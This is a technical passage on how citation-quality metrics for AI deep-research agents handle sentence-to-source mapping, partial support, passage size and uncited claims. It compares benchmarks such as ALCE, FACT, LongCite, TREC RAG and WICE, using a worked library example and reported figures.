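Giving every claim all the citations in its sentence avoids that problem, because no claim can lose a source that the sentence cites. Wyvern goes further and uses all the citations in the paragraph. Sharing citations this way lowers precision, and the loss grows with the number of facts. Suppose a sentence combines three facts from three pages, with one fact on each page. Each claim gets three citations, two of them irrelevant, so precision is 33%. With n facts from n pages, precision is 1/n, even though the writer has cited everything correctly.

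#### Pairs of statements and URLs

*DeepResearch Bench* makes the link between a statement and a page its basic unit. In its citation check, called FACT, a model lists the pairs and merges repeats, and a judge then decides for each remaining pair whether the page supports the statement. FACT reports two numbers:

citation accuracy = supported pairs ÷ all pairs, calculated for each task and then averaged over tasks

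effective citations = supported pairs in all tasks ÷ number of tasks

Removing duplicates prevents an agent from improving its score by repetition. Suppose a report gives the library's opening date in its summary, main text and conclusion, citing page [1] each time, and also contains one statement that its cited page doesn't support. Three of the four pairs pass (75%), but once the duplicates are removed, only one of two does (50%). Duplicates are removed only within a URL, so if the report cites two different pages for the date, both pairs remain and can count as effective citations.

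In tests from spring 2025, Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research had 111 effective citations per task and an accuracy of 81%. Perplexity Deep Research had only 31 but a higher accuracy of 90%. Neither measure covers statements without a URL, because the list excludes them.

FACT also loses some information about citation position before extraction begins. For language models with built-in search tools, *DeepResearch Bench* moved all citations to the ends of sentences to give the reports a uniform format. If a system had linked a page to only half a sentence, the text given to the model that extracts the pairs no longer showed this.

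#### Tracing back to an earlier sentence

All of these rules struggle when the citation is in another sentence. Han and colleagues handle this with *back-tracking*. For each sentence, a model identifies the earlier sentences on which its meaning depends, and the sentence inherits their citations:

candidate citations = citations in the sentence + citations in the earlier sentences it depends on

In one example, a report cites [1] for the claim that multi-junction solar cells reached efficiencies above 45% in laboratories. The next sentence has no citation and attributes "this increase" to layers of different semiconductor materials. Because "this increase" refers back to the first sentence, [1] also applies to the second, and the judge checks whether that page mentions the layers. A later statement that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane doesn't depend on any cited sentence, so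 the model classifies it as unsourced.

The inherited citations are candidates that the judge can still reject. Han and colleagues argue that this makes the method robust to wrong guesses. That is true of an extra citation, which can't make a claim pass unless the cited page supports it. A missed citation does more harm, because the claim may fail even though its source is in the report.

Han and colleagues tested back-tracking on 131 claims. They compared it with collecting every citation in a window around the claim, as Patel and colleagues do in *DeepScholar-Bench*.

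| Method | Share of collected citations that were right | Share of right citations that the method found |
|---|---|---|
| Back-tracking | 71% | 74% |
| Window of 5 | 68% | 80% |
| Window of 15 | 56% | 93% |

Back-tracking collects fewer wrong citations but misses about a quarter of the right ones, and it only slightly outperforms the small window. The test included only claims that the model had already correctly classified as relying on a citation elsewhere, so back-tracking may be less accurate on a complete report.

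Still, the rule lets the metric check much more of a report. Only 62.5% of the claims that needed checking against a source had a citation of their own. Han and colleagues estimate that back-tracking raises the share they could check to about 91%.

#### Spans that the writer marks

The writing model can also mark the text that each citation covers, as some research agents do, including the one in *DEEPRUBRIC*. This format is useful in training. For the library sentence, an agent could mark "opened in 1932" as the span for [1] and "holds 40,000 maps" as the span for [2]. The checker then doesn't have to infer which text each citation covers, although it may still need to add the missing subject before it can judge the second span.

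### The base case under each mapping rule

The table below applies these rules to the same sentence, "The library opened in 1932 and holds 40,000 maps [1][2]." As before, page [1] contains only the date and page [2] only the number of maps. The rows for statement-and-URL pairs give FACT's citation accuracy under precision and have no recall score. All other rows use ALCE's formulas, with each claim in place of a sentence.

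| Mapping rule | What the judge checks | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, with the dependency tree | Whole sentence with [1] and [2] | 100% | 100% |
| Position, nearest assertion only | Date with no page; maps with [1] and [2] | 50% | 50% |
| All citations to every claim | Date with [1] and [2]; maps with [1] and [2] | 100% | 50% |
| Tracing back, if the date claim recovers the citations at the end | Date with [1] and [2]; maps with [1] and [2] | 100% | 50% |
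| Statement-and-URL pairs, well matched | Date with [1]; maps with [2] | – | 100% |
| Statement-and-URL pairs, every combination | Date with [1]; date with [2]; maps with [1]; maps with [2] | – | 50% |
| Statement-and-URL pairs, sentence not split | Whole sentence with [1]; whole sentence with [2] | – | 0% |
| Spans marked by the writer | Date with [1]; maps with [2] | 100% | 100% |

Precision ranges from 0% to 100% across the rows, even though the text and pages are the same in each and both citations are useful. The three rows for pairs come from a single procedure, and their results differ only because of how the extracting model happens to list the pairs. FACT checks one page at a time, so it cannot combine two pages that each support half of an undivided sentence.

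Some of the variation disappears if a metric counts citations instead of pairs. Every claim can still receive all the citations, so none loses its source. A citation passes if it supports at least one claim in the sentence. In the base case, [1] supports the date and [2] supports the maps, so both pass and precision is 100%. The precision rule in *DeepScholar-Bench* is similar. But a metric of this kind can't detect a citation in the wrong place, because a citation can pass by supporting any claim in the sentence.

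Marked spans do allow that. If the agent had marked the date with [2] and the maps with [1], recall and precision would both be 0%, while a checker that pools the pages for the whole sentence would still give 100%. The 0% is reasonable because a reader who follows the link for the date finds a page about maps. But a prompted model can make the same swap when it matches a correct answer's citations to its claims, and the answer then gets 0% because of the checker's mistake.

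## What happens when the sources support only part of a sentence?

In the library example, the sentence "The library opened in 1932 and holds 40,000 maps [1][2]" is partly supported when page [1] contains the opening date but neither page contains the number of maps. ALCE gives the sentence a recall of 0 because the two pages together do not support all of it. A judge with a third verdict for partial support gives it 0.5. A checker that splits the sentence into two claims and checks each against both pages finds support for one of the two, or 50%.

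Readers who see a score of 0 are right not to rely on the whole sentence, but a sentence with an invented date and an invented number of maps would also score 0. A score of 0.5 shows that some support is missing, but not for which claim. The separate verdicts on the two claims do show this, but only to readers who see them, because the information is lost in the 50% average.

The last two scores agree only because the sentence has two facts. They differ for a sentence with five, if the judge counts any support as partial:

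| Facts that the sources support | All-or-nothing | Three-point scale | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

### Why long sentences score lower

Suppose every sentence in a report contains k claims, and the sources support each claim with probability p, independently of the others. A sentence passes the all-or-nothing test only if all k claims have support, so:

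expected claim recall = p

expected sentence recall = p × p × … × p = pᵏ

If each claim is supported with probability p = 0.9, independently of the others, sentence recall is 0.81 for two claims per sentence, 0.59 for five and 0.35 for ten, while claim recall stays at 0.9. Two agents can support the same share of their claims and get very different sentence recall because one puts more claims in each sentence.

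Half credit reduces the drop in scores but makes it harder to distinguish good agents from weaker ones. With ten claims per sentence, nearly all sentences contain both supported and unsupported claims unless p is very high or very low. An agent with p = 0.9 would average 0.67 on the three-point scale, and one with p = 0.6 would average 0.50. As sentences get longer, both averages approach 0.5.

The independence assumption is unrealistic because an agent often takes all the facts in a sentence from one page. If it paraphrases the page closely, they all have support, and if it cites the wrong page, they may all lack it. This clustering raises sentence recall above pᵏ. In a report with 100 sentences of five claims each, if 50 of the 500 claims lack support, claim recall is 90% however those 50 are distributed. Sentence recall is also 90% if they fill ten sentences completely, about 59% if they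 fall at random, and 50% if they fall in 50 different sentences. An agent that habitually adds one unsupported detail to a well-sourced sentence would come close to this last pattern.

### How often support is partial in Wikipedia

*WICE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared Wikipedia sentences with the web articles they cite. GPT-3.5 first split each sentence into subclaims, following six worked examples and an instruction to separate the individual facts. Crowd workers checked 700 sentences and found that for 92.3% of them, the subclaims covered the whole sentence, and that 97.7% of the subclaims were faithful to the original. Kamoi and colleagues corrected the errors by hand.

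Other crowd workers then judged whether the cited articles supported each subclaim fully, partly or not at all. A sentence counted as fully supported if all its subclaims were, and as unsupported if none had any support. All other sentences counted as partly supported. The results for the development set, which has 349 sentences and 949 subclaims, were:

| Unit | Full support | Partial support | No support |
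|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |
| Subclaim | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |

These rates come from sentences chosen to be difficult, not from Wikipedia as a whole. Kamoi and colleagues dropped sentences that yielded only one subclaim or more than six, as well as those that a fairly weak model judged to be fully supported, which left only 16.3% of the sentences.

The table is still useful for comparing scoring rules because they can all be applied to the same human judgments. Counting only full support gives 33% for sentences and 56% for subclaims. Giving half credit for partial support raises these to 60% and 65%. The score can therefore differ by more than 30 points depending on the rule.

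Splitting a sentence into subclaims does not get rid of partial support. Annotators labeled almost a fifth of the subclaims as only partially supported, and they marked about a quarter of the words in those subclaims as unsupported. A claim-based checker with two verdicts still needs a rule for partially supported subclaims.

The same figures can be used for a rough test of whether subclaims are supported independently of each other. The average sentence had 2.7 subclaims, so independence would make about 21% of sentences fully supported (0.558 to the power 2.7). Sentences vary in length, but no mix of sentences with two to six subclaims and the same average could raise that share above about 26%. The actual share was 33%. Completely unsupported sentences made up 12%, compared with at most 6% under independence. Support therefore clusters within sentences, and pᵏ underestimates the share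 that are fully supported here. The clustering may be stronger in ordinary Wikipedia text, because the filter removed many fully supported sentences.

Partly supported sentences are also harder to judge. Kamoi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the relevant evidence and asked whether it fully supported a sentence or one of its subclaims. GPT-4 was right for 92% of subclaims but only 77% of whole sentences. People were right for 94% and 92%, respectively.

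### Where the three-point scale comes from

In 2023, Liu and colleagues had raters label each sentence as fully, partly or not supported, but a partly supported sentence added nothing to recall. Later metrics kept the three labels and gave partial support a value of 0.5, though the definition of "partial" varies among them.

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tests models that answer questions about long documents and cite passages from them. The model divides its answer into statements, and GPT-4o scores the recall of each statement as 0, 0.5 or 1, considering all its cited passages together. GPT-4o's instructions define partial support (0.5) as support for more than half of the statement, but their example has support for exactly half, one of two key points. A statement gets 0 if most of its key points lack support. Full support (1) requires only that the passages support "most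 information" in the statement, though the instructions reserve it for statements that nearly match the source.

TREC's track for retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search a fixed collection and write cited answers, defines levels of support differently. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), a passage gives full support if it supports all the information in a sentence, partial support if it supports some of it, and no support if it supports none. A sentence with one supported fact out of five therefore gets 0.5 from TREC but should get 0 under the instructions in *LongCite*.

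The track turns the labels into two scores:

weighted recall = (fully supported sentences + 0.5 × partly supported sentences) ÷ all sentences

weighted precision = (fully supported sentences + 0.5 × partly supported sentences) ÷ citations judged

Suppose an answer has one sentence with partial support, one with full support and one without a citation. Weighted recall is 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5, and weighted precision is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. The numerators are equal because the assessors judged at most one citation per sentence. Systems could cite up to 20 passages for a sentence, but Thakur and colleagues had the assessors read only the first because reading them all would have cost too much and they preferred to cover more questions.

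This shortcut matters a great deal when a sentence combines sources. The table shows the recall of the library sentence in its three versions:

| Case | ALCE | *LongCite* | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: date on [1], maps on [2] | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Overlap: date on [1], both facts on [2] | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Partial: date on [1], neither fact on [2] | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

TREC gives all three versions 0.5 because in each one, page [1] contains only the date. The score cannot distinguish a sentence that combines two good sources from one with an unsupported half. The score also depends on the order of the markers. With [2] first, the overlap case would get 1 and the partial case would get 0.

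#### Half credit makes the judge matter more

The middle label also leaves more room for judges to differ. NIST assessors and GPT-4o independently judged the same 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages from the 2024 track:

| Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST assessors | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% |

GPT-4o and the assessor chose the same label for 56% of the pairs. In another 15%, GPT-4o found partial support where the assessor found none. If only full support counts, the two judges' averages over these pairs are about five points apart (41% and 46%). With half credit for partial support, the gap grows to eleven points (53% and 64%). Half credit captures more detail about the answers, but here it also makes the score depend more on the judge.

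Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that the 2025 track kept the definitions, the weights and the rule about the first citation. One of their examples of partial support is a sentence about Jackie Robinson breaking racial barriers in sport that also describes racial inequality and representation as continuing critical concerns. The cited passage covers Robinson's entry into baseball and racism in European soccer. The label does not record whether the unsupported part is the lasting influence of Robinson's career, the point about representation or something else.

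A metric can also give graded verdicts on parts of a sentence. *LongCite* and TREC grade whole statements or sentences, while *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), which covers answers based on text and video, describes a score for subclaims. The score treats the documents cited in a sentence as the citations for each of its subclaims, and averages how strongly those documents support the subclaims. It is called precision, although it averages over pieces of the answer, as citation recall does.

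### Subclaims inside a sentence verdict

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WebCiteS*, use subclaims to find partial support but still give each sentence a single verdict. Their dataset has about 7,000 Chinese summaries of web search results, with citations added by trained annotators. One model splits each sentence, and a natural language inference model compares the sentence and its subclaims with the web pages. The rule for sentences is stricter than the rule for citations:

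- A sentence passes if its cited pages support the whole sentence or every one of its subclaims, and no cited page contradicts it.
- A citation passes if the page supports the whole sentence or at least one of its subclaims, and does not contradict the sentence.

In the partial case, the library sentence fails, citation [1] passes and citation [2] fails, so citation precision is 50%. Deng and colleagues also report a "citation recall", but they define it as the share of supporting pages that the sentence cites. Page [1] is the only supporting page in the example, so this recall is 100% even though half of the sentence has no support. Their AIS score, the share of sentences that pass, is the equivalent of ALCE's recall.

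Unlike the three-point scales, the check for contradictions separates a contradicted detail from a missing one. If page [2] gave the number of maps as 30,000, the judge in *LongCite* could still give the sentence 0.5, because its instructions treat both cases alike. Under the rule in *WebCiteS*, citation [2] would fail even if the page also confirmed the opening date.

Deng and colleagues tested whether splitting sentences into subclaims helped their program choose the pages that each sentence in the human-edited summaries should cite. The program found 74.5% of the annotators' citations without subclaims and 82.3% with them. In both cases, 77.7% of its choices matched the annotators'. Most of the newly found citations were presumably to pages that a whole-sentence test misses because they support only part of the sentence.

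Deng and colleagues also check whether a page that the model read but did not cite contains the missing support. GPT-4's citations fully supported 76% of its sentences, and the figure rose to 81% when the program could use any page from the model's input. For ChatGPT, it rose from 75% to 85%. Some apparently unsupported halves therefore have a source that the model failed to cite. In the library example, a third page might give the number of maps, and the model could fix the sentence by citing that page. If the model invented the number, it has to be removed.

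### Should half a sentence earn credit?

A sentence can mislead when its sources support only part of it. Suppose an agent writes that a medicine "lowers blood pressure and is safe during pregnancy" and cites a trial that measured only blood pressure. Claim recall is 50% because both claims get equal weight, but the unsupported claim is the one that could harm a reader. The supported claim may also make it more believable. Scoring the whole sentence 0 is reasonable for someone who will act on it as written.

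All-or-nothing scoring has the opposite fault of penalizing a small error as heavily as a fabrication. A sentence with four correct facts and one wrong year gets the same 0 as a sentence whose source does not exist. If a developer improves an agent so that it supports four of the five facts in each sentence instead of one, the score stays at 0 until the fifth is also supported.

The three-point scale does not solve this problem, because it gives 0.5 both to the sentence about the medicine and to the one with the wrong year. Averaging loses more information, since a report in which every sentence has partial support gets the same score as one in which half the sentences have full support and the rest have none. The judge has already assigned the labels, so publishing the separate shares of full, partial and no support would avoid this second problem without extra work. Identifying the dangerous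 half of a sentence would also require a measure of how much each claim matters, which none of these metrics includes.

### The size of the cited passage

Whether a citation supports all or only part of a sentence also depends on how the source is divided. Suppose a page reads, "The library opened in 1932. It has since moved twice. It now holds 40,000 maps." If an agent writes that the library opened in 1932 and holds 40,000 maps, a citation to the page's first sentence supports only the date, while a citation to the whole paragraph supports both facts.

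Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this division in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*. They gave four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, 585 questions about long documents. The models always saw the complete document, divided into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and cited chunks by number. A judge scored recall as 0, 0.5 or 1 for all the cited chunks together. Precision was the share of cited chunks that contained anything relevant to the statement. The main result, citation F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

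Larger chunks contain more text, which could raise the score by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore compared only statements that cited a similar total number of sentences. For example, they might compare eight one-sentence chunks with one eight-sentence chunk. The scores for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Total sentences cited | F1 with the smallest chunks compared | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.51 (1 sentence) | 0.59 (2 sentences) |
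| 4–7 | 0.51 (1 sentence) | 0.69 (4 sentences) |
| 8–15 | 0.37 (1 sentence) | 0.67 (8 sentences) |
| 16–31 | 0.40 (2 sentences) | 0.68 (4 sentences) |
| 32–63 | 0.50 (4 sentences) | 0.69 (32 sentences) |

The smallest chunks were not the best in any of the 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text. Chunks of four or eight sentences were the best in 12 of them. The median gain over the smallest chunks was 40%, while the accuracy of the answers hardly changed. Chunk size also changed the ranking of the models. Among statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-8B scored higher than GPT-OSS-120B with two-sentence chunks (0.54 to 0.39) but lower with four-sentence chunks (0.55 to 0.69).

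Wang and colleagues suggest that short chunks separate facts from the context that makes them usable as evidence. In their example, one sentence names a person, Alberic III, and a later sentence gives the family relationship in question. The model answers correctly but cites only the sentence with the name, so its evidence is incomplete.

Part of the gain probably comes from the precision rule. A 16-sentence chunk passes if any of its sentences is relevant, whereas eight two-sentence chunks must each contain something relevant. For GPT-OSS-120B, precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence chunks to 0.85 with 16-sentence chunks. Wang and colleagues reply that recall does not have this bias, and that it peaked below the largest chunk size in 15 of 16 combinations. That is good evidence against the largest chunks, but it does not show how much of the gain from small to medium chunks is real.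 The comparison may also involve different kinds of statements. A statement that needs ten separate citations may be harder to support than one that needs a single block, even if the total amount of text is similar.

Other, less controlled results point in the same direction. When Deng and colleagues halved the maximum length of the passages models could cite, the share of fully supported sentences fell for all three models tested, from 72% to 65% for ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues, who favour short citations, think longer ones gave commercial models an unfair advantage on summaries of government reports.

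The best chunk size also depends on the task. *L-CiteEval* (2024), a benchmark for long documents, uses small chunks for summaries because the information is spread out, and large chunks for questions about a single document. But in the tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama-70B's summaries of government reports scored best with 16-sentence chunks, while answers that required combining facts from several documents scored best with four-sentence chunks. Using half of the questions to choose a chunk size for each task raised F1 on the other half by 16% to 30% over one-sentence chunks.

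Models may not need to cite passages of a fixed size. Zhang and colleagues let GLM-4 cite any continuous range of sentences, and its average F1 was 65.4, compared with 51.6 when it had to cite fixed chunks of 128 tokens (word pieces). The ranges averaged 169 tokens, so their greater length may explain some of the difference. But a range can also start and end where the evidence does, while a fixed chunk may cut a sentence in two.

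The judge may also miss cited evidence when the passages are too long. *ALiiCE* includes a case in which the pooled passages exceeded the length the entailment model could handle. Splitting the sentence into claims helps because each claim needs only its own passages.

The usual argument for short citations is that people can check them faster. Wang and colleagues did not measure checking speed, but they found that models that had to cite individual sentences often cited about nine separate ones for a statement, and only 30% to 39% of those were relevant. When the researchers annotated a sample, they often had to read beyond chunks of one or two sentences to judge a statement. With chunks of 16 or more sentences, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part.

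## What happens to claims that carry no citation?

An uncited claim can't add to the numerator of citation recall, because the judge has no page to check it against. Including the claim in the denominator counts it as a failure, while excluding it means that an agent's score doesn't depend on how many claims it leaves uncited.

Suppose an agent writes a short report on the map library with ten claims, one per sentence. Six have a citation, and the cited pages support five of them. The other four claims have no citation. Three of these are specific facts: the library holds 40,000 maps, the oldest map dates from 1570, and twelve people work there. The fourth is that an atlas is a book of maps, which few readers would expect to see sourced.

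| What the metric divides by | Score |
|---|---|
| The six cited claims | 5/6 = 83% |
| All ten claims | 5/10 = 50% |
| The nine claims that need a source | 5/9 = 56% |

ALCE gives 50% because it counts every uncited sentence as a failure, even the one about atlases. Metrics that start from pairs of statements and URLs, such as FACT, count only the cited claims and give 83%. The citation accuracy score for research reports in *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) also starts from such pairs. To get 56%, a metric must first identify which claims need a source.

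The scores for cited claims and for all claims differ by a single factor, the share of claims with a citation:

score over all claims = score over cited claims × share of claims that have a citation

In the example this is 5/6 × 6/10 = 5/10. If the agent deletes the one citation that fails, the score over cited claims rises from 83% to 100%, but the score over all claims stays at 50%. A report with no citations has no score over cited claims, because the fraction is 0/0.

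### Uncited claims inside cited sentences

Now suppose the agent folds the four uncited claims into the cited sentences, as in "The library opened in 1932 [1] and holds 40,000 maps." Six sentences remain, all with a citation, so a whole-sentence metric no longer finds any uncited text. If the cited pages mention none of the four claims, and the judge requires support for everything in a sentence, the score depends on where the claims end up:

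| Where the four uncited claims go | Sentences that pass |
|---|---|
| All into the sentence that already fails | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Two into the failing sentence, two into different supported ones | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Each into a different supported sentence | 1 of 6 (17%) |

Every row has the same claims and pages. A sentence check catches an uncited claim by failing the sentence that contains it, so the claim doesn't change the result if the sentence already fails for another reason.

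The check wrongly credits a citation when the judge is lenient. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies *LongCite*'s instructions to research reports, so a citation needs to support only most of a sentence. If a sentence has three supported claims and a fourth, uncited claim that appears on no page, its citation can get full credit for all four.

A sentence can also pass because page [1] happens to give the number of maps, even though the agent put the marker after the date. This credits the agent with a citation it didn't provide for the number, but it does little harm, since a reader who opens the page will find the number there.

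A claim-based checker has the same problem in another form. If it assigns citations by position, "holds 40,000 maps" stays uncited and the score over cited claims is still 5/6. If it assigns every claim all the citations in its sentence, all ten claims count as cited and the score drops to 5/10.

### How far apart the two scores are

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives both scores for the same reports. It studies how well research agents revise their reports after feedback, but also scores the first drafts. GPT-4.1-mini extracted the claims from each report, with zero, one or several URLs per claim, and judged whether the cited pages supported them. A smaller model had first shortened each page to about a fifth of its length, which may have removed some evidence. That would lower both scores.

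citation faithfulness = supported claims ÷ claims with at least one citation

claim groundedness = supported claims ÷ all extracted claims

The extraction prompt leaves out opinions, advice and hypotheticals, but not common knowledge. An uncited claim counts as ungrounded even if any encyclopedia would confirm it, so "groundedness" is a slightly misleading name. In the library report, faithfulness would be 5/6 and groundedness 5/10.

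The table shows first drafts on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research. The claim counts are averages per report.

| Agent | Claims | With a citation | Faithfulness | Groundedness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 60.4 | 37.0 | 82.6% | 51.8% | 30.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 44.8 | 22.2 | 80.3% | 41.4% | 38.9 |
| DR Tulu | 70.2 | 54.3 | 79.0% | 62.1% | 16.9 |
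| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 148.0 | 124.2 | 75.3% | 64.8% | 10.5 |

Sonar comes last on faithfulness and first on groundedness. Across these four agents and the three question sets Chen and colleagues used, the gap between the two scores ranged from 10.5 to 38.9 points, much larger than most differences between agents on either measure.

The average Sonar report had about 24 uncited claims and the average OpenAI report about 23. Sonar's share of uncited claims is lower because its reports contain more than three times as many claims. They also contain more cited claims that fail the check, about 26 per report against 4 or 5 for OpenAI. Someone who wanted to verify every claim would therefore have more left to check in a Sonar report, despite its higher groundedness.

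Revision often removed citations but left the claims in place. When Chen and colleagues asked only for a change of format, OpenAI's reports kept almost all their claims (64.0 before, 62.9 after, averaged over the three sets), but the number with a citation fell from 29.3 to 22.9. In an extreme case, 68% of Sonar's revised reports had no citations after it was asked to reflect on its report and revise it. On ResearcherBench, Sonar's groundedness fell by 59 points and its faithfulness by 67. The fall in faithfulness suggests that Chen and colleagues scored reports without citations as 0, which is sensible, though the formula doesn't specify it.

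### Checking uncited statements on the web

A metric can also test uncited statements separately. *ReportBench* extracts them, removes common knowledge and anything that the report's references already support, and has Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the rest using web access. Each model judges every remaining statement three times, and the majority of the six votes decides whether the statement is correct.

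| System | Cited statements that match their source | Uncited statements judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 72.9% | 92.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with search | 73.7% | 92.6% |
| OpenAI o3 with search | 31.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 59.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 44.9% | 98.5% |

Uncited statements scored higher than cited ones for all six systems. The two tests differ in difficulty, though, so this doesn't mean that a statement is safer without a citation. A cited statement has to match one particular page, while an uncited one passes if a model finds enough support anywhere on the web. Agents may also cite sources mainly for specific or surprising facts, which are easier to get wrong.

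The six votes are less independent than they appear, since both judges come from the same model family. The judges also gave the highest marks to the two systems that run on the same models as they do, but they are not uniformly biased towards Google, because Gemini Deep Research scored lower than OpenAI's agent.

In the library report, this procedure would drop the remark about atlases and look up the other three uncited claims. If all three are true, the report scores 5/6 for its cited claims and 3/3 for its uncited ones. Even then, the reader has no link for the number of maps. Counting the uncited statements as failures instead would lower OpenAI's 79% to about 55% and Gemini's 73% to about 48%.

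### Six classes of claim

Han and colleagues sort every claim into one of six classes before verifying any. The classes are based on whether the claim needs outside evidence and where in the report that evidence is.

| Class | Definition | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | The sentence has its own citation | "Multi-junction solar cells achieve efficiencies above 45% [1]" |
| B | The citation is elsewhere in the same section or paragraph | A follow-up sentence explaining that efficiency |
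| C | The citation is in an earlier section or paragraph | A later reference back to the solar-cell studies |
| D | The text recaps the report's own content | "In conclusion, this paper reviewed recent advances" |
| E | The claim needs no citation | Photosynthesis converts light energy into chemical energy |
| F | The claim needs a source, but the report gives none | The panels last 50 years without degradation |

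The judge checks only A, B and C. Two of the resulting scores show what happens to the rest:

claim factuality = supported claims in A, B and C ÷ all claims in A, B and C

evidence coverage = claims in A, B and C ÷ all claims

If none of the uncited claims in the library report relates to an earlier citation, six claims are in class A, three in F and one in E. Evidence coverage is then 6/10, and claim factuality is 5/6, the same as if the metric had ignored uncited text. This is a little odd, since Han and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for leaving uncited claims unchecked. Their method finds a source for many claims in classes B and C, but an invented fact with no source anywhere doesn't change factuality, and it lowers evidence coverage by no more than a harmless recap does.

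A third score, the amount of information, counts supported claims together with those in D and E. The library report gets 5 + 1 = 6. Moving the three unsourced facts from F to E would raise this to 9 without changing factuality or coverage. Moving them to B, treating them as covered by an earlier citation, would change both ratios. If the cited page then failed to support them, factuality would be 5/9 and coverage 9/10. The scores therefore depend a good deal on the labels, which a language model assigns.

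### Does this sentence need a citation?

Hirsch and colleagues apply a filter before they calculate citation recall. A model reads a sentence in its context and decides whether it needs a citation, and they discard it if the answer is no. The prompt, which they adapted from *LongCite*, exempts introductions to later material, transitions, summaries, and inferences from what the text has already established. It differs from the six-class prompt on two common kinds of sentence:

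| Uncited sentence | Filter adapted from *LongCite* | Six-class prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | Needs a citation | Needs none (E) |
| Conclusion drawn from earlier findings | Needs none | Needs evidence (B, C or F) |
| Recap of the report's own content | Needs none | Needs none (D) |
| Specific fact with no source | Needs a citation | Needs evidence (F) |

So the library report's third score is 5/9 only if the test exempts common knowledge. Taken literally, the filter that Hirsch and colleagues use requires a source for the remark about atlases too, which makes the score 5/10. They then use the six-class prompt to find the citations that belong to a sentence, and that prompt returns none for class E, so the remark needs a citation but can't be given one. In practice the model may still treat the remark as common knowledge and exempt it.

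The six-class prompt is ambiguous in places. Its definition of class E includes an author's own findings, but a warning beside it excludes a paper's findings. One worked example, the claim that "our new material is stable", has two possible labels, E or F. Another puts the remark "This is crucial" in class B because the sentence before it has a citation, so the judge would have to look for support for an opinion.

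#### How reliable the labels are

Han and colleagues tested the labels by having people classify 728 claims from two reports and comparing the results with those of several models. GPT-5-mini, with the settings they chose for the benchmark, had an F1 of about 68 out of 100 on the six classes. It scored 79 when A, B and C were merged into one group and D, E and F into another. GPT-5.2 cost several times as much and scored 63 on the six classes and 81 on the two groups.

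The 5/9 depends on distinguishing claims that need a source from those that don't, but the two-group figure doesn't test whether models can do this. It groups class F, the claims that need a source and lack one, with class E, common knowledge, so a model could confuse the two every time and still get full marks.

It is also unclear how well people agree on whether a sentence needs a citation. Hirsch and colleagues had pairs of annotators label 50 sentences, with "no citation needed" as one of six options. Cohen's kappa was 0.71, and the automatic method matched the final human label for 76% of sentences. Both figures cover all six options, so agreement on the need for a citation alone may be much higher or much lower.

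If the test removes only uncited claims, a report's score must lie between groundedness, where the test removes none of them, and faithfulness, where it removes them all. For the library report, that range is 50% to 83%. For OpenAI's first drafts on ResearcherBench, it is 41% to 80%, so the test's instructions could nearly double the score. For Sonar, it is only 65% to 75%. Publishing both groundedness and faithfulness would let readers judge how much the score depends on the test.

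### Where the missing citations go

An agent may have invented an uncited claim, or it may have had a source and lost it before the final report. Hirsch and colleagues traced such claims in three open multi-agent systems (Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit), using 20 questions from *DeepResearch Bench*. In all three systems, some agents summarise web pages, others turn the results into notes, and an *orchestrator* puts together the final report.

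For every sentence that needs a citation and fails the recall check, the method starts with the agent that wrote it and compares the sentence with that agent's input:

1. If the input doesn't fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination.
2. If the input supports the sentence only with the help of passages that have no citation, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. If the passages have citations but the sentence has none, the error is an uncited output.
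4. If the sentence has citations but lacks some that it needs, its citations are insufficient.

If none of these applies, the method moves to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the comparison until it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. Uncited outputs made up 48% of the orchestrator's errors, and hallucinations made up about 30%. In one case, a note correctly linked a statement about Berkshire Hathaway's major holdings to the company's 1992 shareholder letter, but the orchestrator left out the link when it paraphrased the statement. A metric based only on cited claims would miss this error. A metric based on all claims would count it the same as a fabrication, although the agent could fix it by copying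 the link from its own notes.

MS-Agent's recall is low partly because its reports sometimes cite the system's internal notes by number instead of the web pages behind them. Readers can't open those notes, so Hirsch and colleagues don't count these markers as citations. The researchers also discard any URL that the system never retrieved. By contrast, 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often cited a real page for a precise but invented statistic. A metric restricted to cited claims would catch these errors.

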